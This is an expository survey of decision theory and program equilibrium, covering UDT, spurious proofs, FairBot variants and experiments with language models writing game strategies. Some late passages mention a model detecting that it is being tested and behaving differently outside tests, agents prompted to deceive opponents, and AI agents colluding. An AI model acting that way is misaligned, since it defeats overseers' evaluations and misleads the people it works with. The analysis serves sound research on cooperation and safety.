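In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent that maximises expected utility would gain nothing by modifying its later self. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

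Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying just loses it $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45, so a UDT agent pays, without having to rewrite itself beforehand.

One version of UDT chooses a complete policy in a single step. If the payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, every policy that involves self-modification can be matched by an equally good one that doesn't, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later decision to trust. They prove a similar result for a version that makes each decision separately, but under much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification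 can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must judge the value of its future choice as well as if it knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

Demski and colleagues hope to combine UDT with logical induction, but so far they have only conjectures. UDT relies on early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski's more recent project uses agents that do update. It models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when one should trust the other. The project is described on the page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

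### Choosing by proof

In the 2011 forum post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev, who later proved the FairBot result, turned UDT into a program that uses proofs to choose its actions. The agent has its own source code, A, and its environment's source code, U. For each action a, it looks for a proof in PA of a statement of the form "if A takes a, then U returns payoff u". It then takes the action with the highest proved payoff.

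According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an advantage of this design is that nobody has to tell the agent where the environment contains copies of it, because the proofs take them into account. When the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, PA proves that the agent gets 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so the agent cooperates.

Yet it can fail at a much easier problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about the money:

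```
A:  search, up to some limit, for a proof of
      "if A takes 5, U pays x, and if A takes 10, U pays y"
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10, and x > y
    if the search finds one, take 5; otherwise take 10

U:  pay 5 if A takes 5; pay 10 if A takes 10
```

The search may succeed and lead the agent to take $5, even though it seems that the search should fail and the agent should take $10. To see why, let P be the sentence "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0".

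1. Suppose P has a proof and the search is long enough to find it. Then A takes 5.
2. U therefore pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not take 10, so the second half is true as well, since its "if" part is false.
4. PA can verify all this from the two programs, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem PA proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes $5.

PA's theorem "If A takes 10, U pays 0" is true, but only because A does not take 10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More computation does not correct the mistake, because A's choice makes the statement true.

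The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses "P has a proof" with "this search finds a proof of P". The bounded version of Löb's theorem answers this objection when the search limit is large enough, as it does for DUPOC. The post also objects that the agent seems built to look for one particular kind of statement. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they "slightly cheated" by making $5 the response to a proof and $10 the default.

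### Why the order of the search matters

A fairer agent would accept any proofs about the payoffs and take the action with the higher proven payoff. Its choice depends on which proofs it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it quickly proves the true payoffs in this simple environment and takes the $10. But in a complicated environment the true payoffs may need long proofs, while a spurious proof can stay short because it does not have to trace what the environment does.

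The proof search may also be biased. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a separate program supplies the agent with proofs, and the agent checks that each one is valid. A malicious supplier can still mislead the agent with a valid but spurious proof.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly how the search order affects the choice. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given statement has a proof in PA. For each action, the agent uses the oracle to check the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that provably follows from taking that action.

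Suppose the agent A first tries a payoff of 5 for taking $5 and a payoff of 0 for taking $10. If PA proved that A does not take $10, it would also prove "if A takes $10, U pays 0". A would then record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and would take the $5. So PA proves that if "A does not take $10" is provable in PA, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A does not take $10, and A takes the $5. If A instead tries a payoff of 10 first for the $10, this argument fails and A takes the $10.

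Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of order guarantees the best result for every set of payoffs. For each action, the agent must start with a payoff at least as high as any it could receive.

### Playing chicken with the universe

This order works much like a repair Vladimir Nesov had proposed. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that it will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action at once. This rule is called "playing chicken with the universe".

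If PA is sound, the agent never finds a proof that it will not take some action, because it would then take that action and make PA wrong. So PA cannot prove a false payoff for an action by first proving that the agent will not take it. If the agent has a halting oracle and is in an environment where the true payoff of each action has a proof, it takes the best action.

The guarantee is weaker when the proof search is limited. If an agent always halts, PA can prove what it does, if only by tracing the whole computation. So there are proofs that the agent will not take certain actions, and the check can only ensure that none of them is short. A spurious proof that taking $10 yields nothing can be combined with a proof that taking it yields $10 to prove that the agent does not take $10. The check is sure to exclude the spurious proof only if this combined proof fits within the check's limit,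 and it may not fit when the true payoff is hard to prove.

Benson-Tilsen notes that the rule makes the agent sabotage its self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents a dilemma in which an agent that obeys proofs about its own actions is vulnerable to spurious proofs, while one that defies them is vulnerable to "troll bridge" problems.

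An agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent would then cross only if it was playing chicken, meaning that it had proved it would not cross. Then PA would prove both that the agent crosses and that it does not, so PA would be inconsistent and the bridge would blow up. So if PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to an explosion. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent therefore does not cross, although PA is consistent and the bridge is safe.

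### Do these problems depend on acting on proofs?

These results are theorems once the programs and proof systems are given. But having the agents act only on proofs is a modelling choice, and so is interpreting "if I took the $10, I would get u" as a logical conditional.

Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent is not vulnerable to the $5 and $10 problem, because it only needs a proof about the action it actually takes. The same is true of an agent that accepts any payoff above a fixed level. The problem returns for an agent that keeps a default action unless it can prove that another is better, since it must compare an action it takes with one it does not.

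One objection is that real agents do not need proofs to act. Fallenstein and Soares agree that it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about the physical world by formal logic. But they argue that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving AI would probably use it when it needed very high confidence in a new version of itself. They also expect similar problems to arise without proofs. Their example is a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle but is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

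The $5 and $10 problem also has a counterpart in probability theory. An agent that is certain it will not take the $10 cannot calculate its expected payoff given that it does, because the calculation divides zero by zero. The Löbian obstacle is weaker for logical inductors, which can largely trust their later beliefs. However, logical inductors do not settle how an agent should choose. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a case where an agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions would prefer to switch to a different decision theory.

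## Cooperation by simulation or partial information, and its relevance to AI systems

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. The obvious rule is to run the opponent's program with one's own source code as input and copy the action it returns. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but when two programs both follow the rule, they cause the infinite regress that Howard noticed, in which each run waits for the next and neither program ever returns an action.

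### ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with a small random chance of not simulating at all:

```
ε-grounded FairBot:
    with probability ε, cooperate
    otherwise, run the opponent on this program's source code
               and copy the action it returns
```

When two copies meet, the chain of simulations stops at each level with probability ε. The chance that it passes n levels without stopping is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. For ε = 0.01, each player's program sets off 99 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates outright, and each program above it copies the action of the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate, however small ε is.

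Now take any opponent that halts, and suppose it cooperates with probability p against ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating, so the opponent expects:

```
3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p  =  3ε + (2 − 3ε)p
```

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p, its probability of cooperating, so it does best by always cooperating, which gets it 2. DefectBot gets only 0.03 on average when ε = 0.01. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium, even if they differ in spacing, programming language or the value of ε. Unlike the original FairBot, they are slightly exploitable, losing ε on average to DefectBot.

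Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the program, the earlier rounds take place inside the simulation. The same method can turn other strategies that react only to the opponent's last move into programs for a single game.

ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could safely defect. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld says it is not obvious how bad this is. A strategic opponent might choose at random between CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, and further programs that each test behaviour towards the one before. Defecting against CooperateBot would then be costly against the next program in the list.

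Programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs about them. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) pairs the original FairBot with the ε-grounded one. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program does too, either outright or by copying. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates would make its own conclusion true, and Löb's theorem again shows that both programs cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. If PrudentBot accepts opponents that defect against DefectBot with probability at least 1 − ε, it and the ε-grounded program also cooperate.

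### Which payoffs simulation can sustain

ε-grounded FairBot does not extend easily to three players. A program that simulates both of the others, each with probability 1 − ε, starts almost two simulations on average if ε is small. Each of those starts almost two more, and the process may never end.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by having each program draw a random number, T, of imaginary earlier rounds and then simulate every player at each of those rounds. The program chooses the random numbers that the simulated programs receive so that programs of the same kind draw a smaller T. No chain of simulations can then be longer than T. The program can also react to the whole imaginary history, whereas ε-grounded FairBot can react to only one action. If these programs don't store results, they repeat the same simulations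 so often that their expected running time is infinite for small ε. If they store and reuse results, that time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

The outcomes these programs can sustain depend on whether they have access to the same random numbers. If they do, they can sustain any average of the game's outcomes that gives every player strictly more than their minmax payoff. This includes the shared coin toss in the fighting game, which Tennenholtz's programs could not reproduce.

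If each program has only its own random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate defects, he gets 14 unless both others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability ¾. It can do so in a way that the other two each detect with probability at most ¾, independently of each other, so they both hire a lawyer with probability at most 9/16. The rest of the time, the first pirate averages ¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10 = 13. He therefore expects 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75, which is more than his fair share of 10. If the others punish him by defecting instead, he still gets about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, programs that use each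 other's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation in this game.

The prisoner's dilemma does not have this problem because each player's payoff is the sum of a separate contribution from each action. In such games, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation without shared randomness can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minmax payoff.

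### Is simulation cheaper than proof?

Oesterheld argued that simulating an opponent takes less computation than searching for proofs about it. A program that looks for a proof by trying every possible text in order needs time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues accept this but reply that the program doesn't have to search in that order. If both copies of DUPOC try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second, and the bounded Löb theorem still applies.

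This answers the objection for opponents that the designer can anticipate. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that the details of the proof depend on how each program is written, and that speed trades off against tolerance for differences in code. They conjecture that two DUPOCs with a well-guided search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of their matches by proving theorems about the programs, because running the exhaustive searches would be impractical.

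A smaller ε leaves less room for exploitation but makes the chain of simulations longer, roughly in proportion to 1/ε. If the programs were large neural networks, ε = 0.01 would mean about a hundred runs per player for a single decision. In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan calls this repeated simulation wasteful. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a compiler could recognise two ε-grounded FairBots and work out the result without running every level. The compiler would in effect be proving a simple fact about the code, so the simulation and proof approaches partly overlap.

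### When agents see only part of each other

So far each program has had its opponent's complete code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies agents that see only a single number, which measures how much the two agents differ. A natural policy is to cooperate if the number is below a threshold and defect otherwise. Two agents with this policy can cooperate without knowing anything else about each other.

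Suppose that two agents with the threshold policy always recognise each other as similar, and that an agent which switches to unconditional defection exceeds the threshold with probability d. The defector then gets 3 with probability 1 − d and 0 otherwise. An agent gains nothing by switching if 3(1 − d) is at most 2, so the number is informative enough if it lets agents detect at least one such defector in three.

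Similarity can also matter without any detection. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) assumes that an agent considering a change of strategy treats this as evidence that similar agents will make the same change. The probability that the other agent changes too is b. When b = 0, the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when b = 1, exact copies choose the strategy that is best for both.

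In our prisoner's dilemma the turning point is b = 1/3, above which mutual cooperation is stable and mutual defection is not. An agent that switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects 3(1 − b), which is less than 2 if b is above 1/3. An agent that switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1, which is positive if b is above 1/3. But the argument relies on an agent counting its own choice as evidence about the other's, which not everyone accepts as a reason to act. The threshold policy doesn't need this assumption, because the other agent's action actually responds to the score.

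Duclaux and colleagues study partial information more generally. Each program receives probabilities for its opponent's identity over a fixed list of programs. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. For example, if DUPOC receives probability 0.7 for another DUPOC and 0.3 for DefectBot, it cooperates at caution 0.6 and defects at caution 0.8. DUPOC can now be exploited, since it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be DefectBot.

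They also prove a condition under which partial information is useless. If each player can always switch to a program that takes any action they like but looks the same to the opponent, the switch cannot affect the opponent's action. Each player is then in effect choosing an action against a fixed action. The outcomes of equilibria in which each player picks a program with certainty are therefore exactly those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

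Oesterheld recalls that in an early tournament of programs that could read each other's code, some entrants checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winner included such words but defected anyway.

Duclaux and colleagues tested levels of information between none and complete in experiments with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. One set of signals was based on differences in how the programs behave, and another on differences in how their code looks. For each level of transparency, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

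With signals about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At caution 0.5 the transparency threshold was 0.14 with signals about behaviour and 0.07 with signals about code. At caution 1, cooperation required complete transparency with both kinds of signal.

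The exact numbers depend on the eight programs chosen and on an assumption about two of DUPOC's matches. The results of those matches depend on the same open question about proof length as bounded PrudentBot's results. If the assumption is reversed, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can read a program without running it or proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models do this on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a Python library. A model saw the code of one strategy and had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the strategies to get the correct answers.

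The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time. To check that the models were not relying on descriptive names, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and disguised the class names, which made little difference. When they replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings, o4-mini still scored 84%. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

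In a second experiment, agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents saw the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one in Python, and the two new programs then played ten rounds. The programs could also read each other's code while playing. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take coins of the other player's colour at that player's expense.

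Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, cooperative agents to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and deceptive agents to deceive where it helped. All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, but the exploitation was moderate, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate how a mixed population would evolve. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

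These results are weak evidence for cooperation through reading code. The programs played each game for ten rounds, so they could reward and punish each other's earlier moves without reading any code. They inspected the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. A test of program equilibrium would need a one-round game.

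This work is part of Cooperative AI, a research programme that Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). The programme studies how AI systems can find mutually beneficial outcomes with each other and with people, including by making commitments that others can rely on. Cooperation between AI agents can also be unwanted, as when they collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists collusion as a main type of risk, alongside conflict and failures to coordinate.

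### Do the results carry over to real AI systems?

In program games, the code that a player shows is the code that acts. Critch and colleagues build this into their definitions by giving every agent a valid copy of its own source code. In practice, a company could publish one program and run another. A trusted party that runs both players' programs, as a tournament organiser does, would prevent this. Cooper and colleagues also mention smart contracts, programs that run on a public blockchain, where anyone can check the code. Either arrangement is much easier for a short program than for a large AI model on its owner's servers. Owners may also prefer to keep their code secret. Oesterheld gives the example of trading firms, which do not want competitors to know how their algorithms work because one firm's gain is largely another's loss.

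An agent that has the right code may still be unable to use it. If the code is a neural network's weights, a long list of numbers, it may be impossible in practice to prove anything useful about what the network will do. Cooper and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer simulation, which only requires running the network. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead have language models write strategies as ordinary source code, which other models can read. Their method repeatedly revises one agent's code in response to the other's, using the resulting payoffs and software tests as feedback. They report that it solves several simple coordination games and a cooperative task on a grid.

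Readable code commits an agent only if the code, and not the model that wrote it, determines what the agent does. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, for instance, the agents could replace their programs after every stage. Another hope is that agents could act on well-founded beliefs about each other instead of proofs. In the AXRP interview, Filan says that something like Löb's theorem may or may not hold in that case.

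Testing a model does not remove the need to understand it, because the model may behave differently outside the tests. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this is a case of their theorem. If the opponent sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the player can change the program's behaviour on all other inputs without being noticed, and the incentive to defect returns. Tests can still deter defection if the program cannot distinguish them from the real interaction. Cooper and colleagues' programs have this property when they simulate each other, since a simulated program cannot detect the simulation. This is harder to ensure with AI models, because a model may detect that it is being tested.

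A program game can have many equilibria, and designers who work separately may aim for different ones. This may be less of a problem in the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld shows that DUPOC, the adjusted PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with each other, so designers need not agree on a method. When Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of the eight programs with complete transparency, every population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

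The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but many other games have several, and each side prefers a different one. If one program accepts only an equal split and the other accepts only 60% for itself, they may punish each other even though both are willing to cooperate. Oesterheld says in the interview that it is unclear how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates on terms that slightly favour the opponent.
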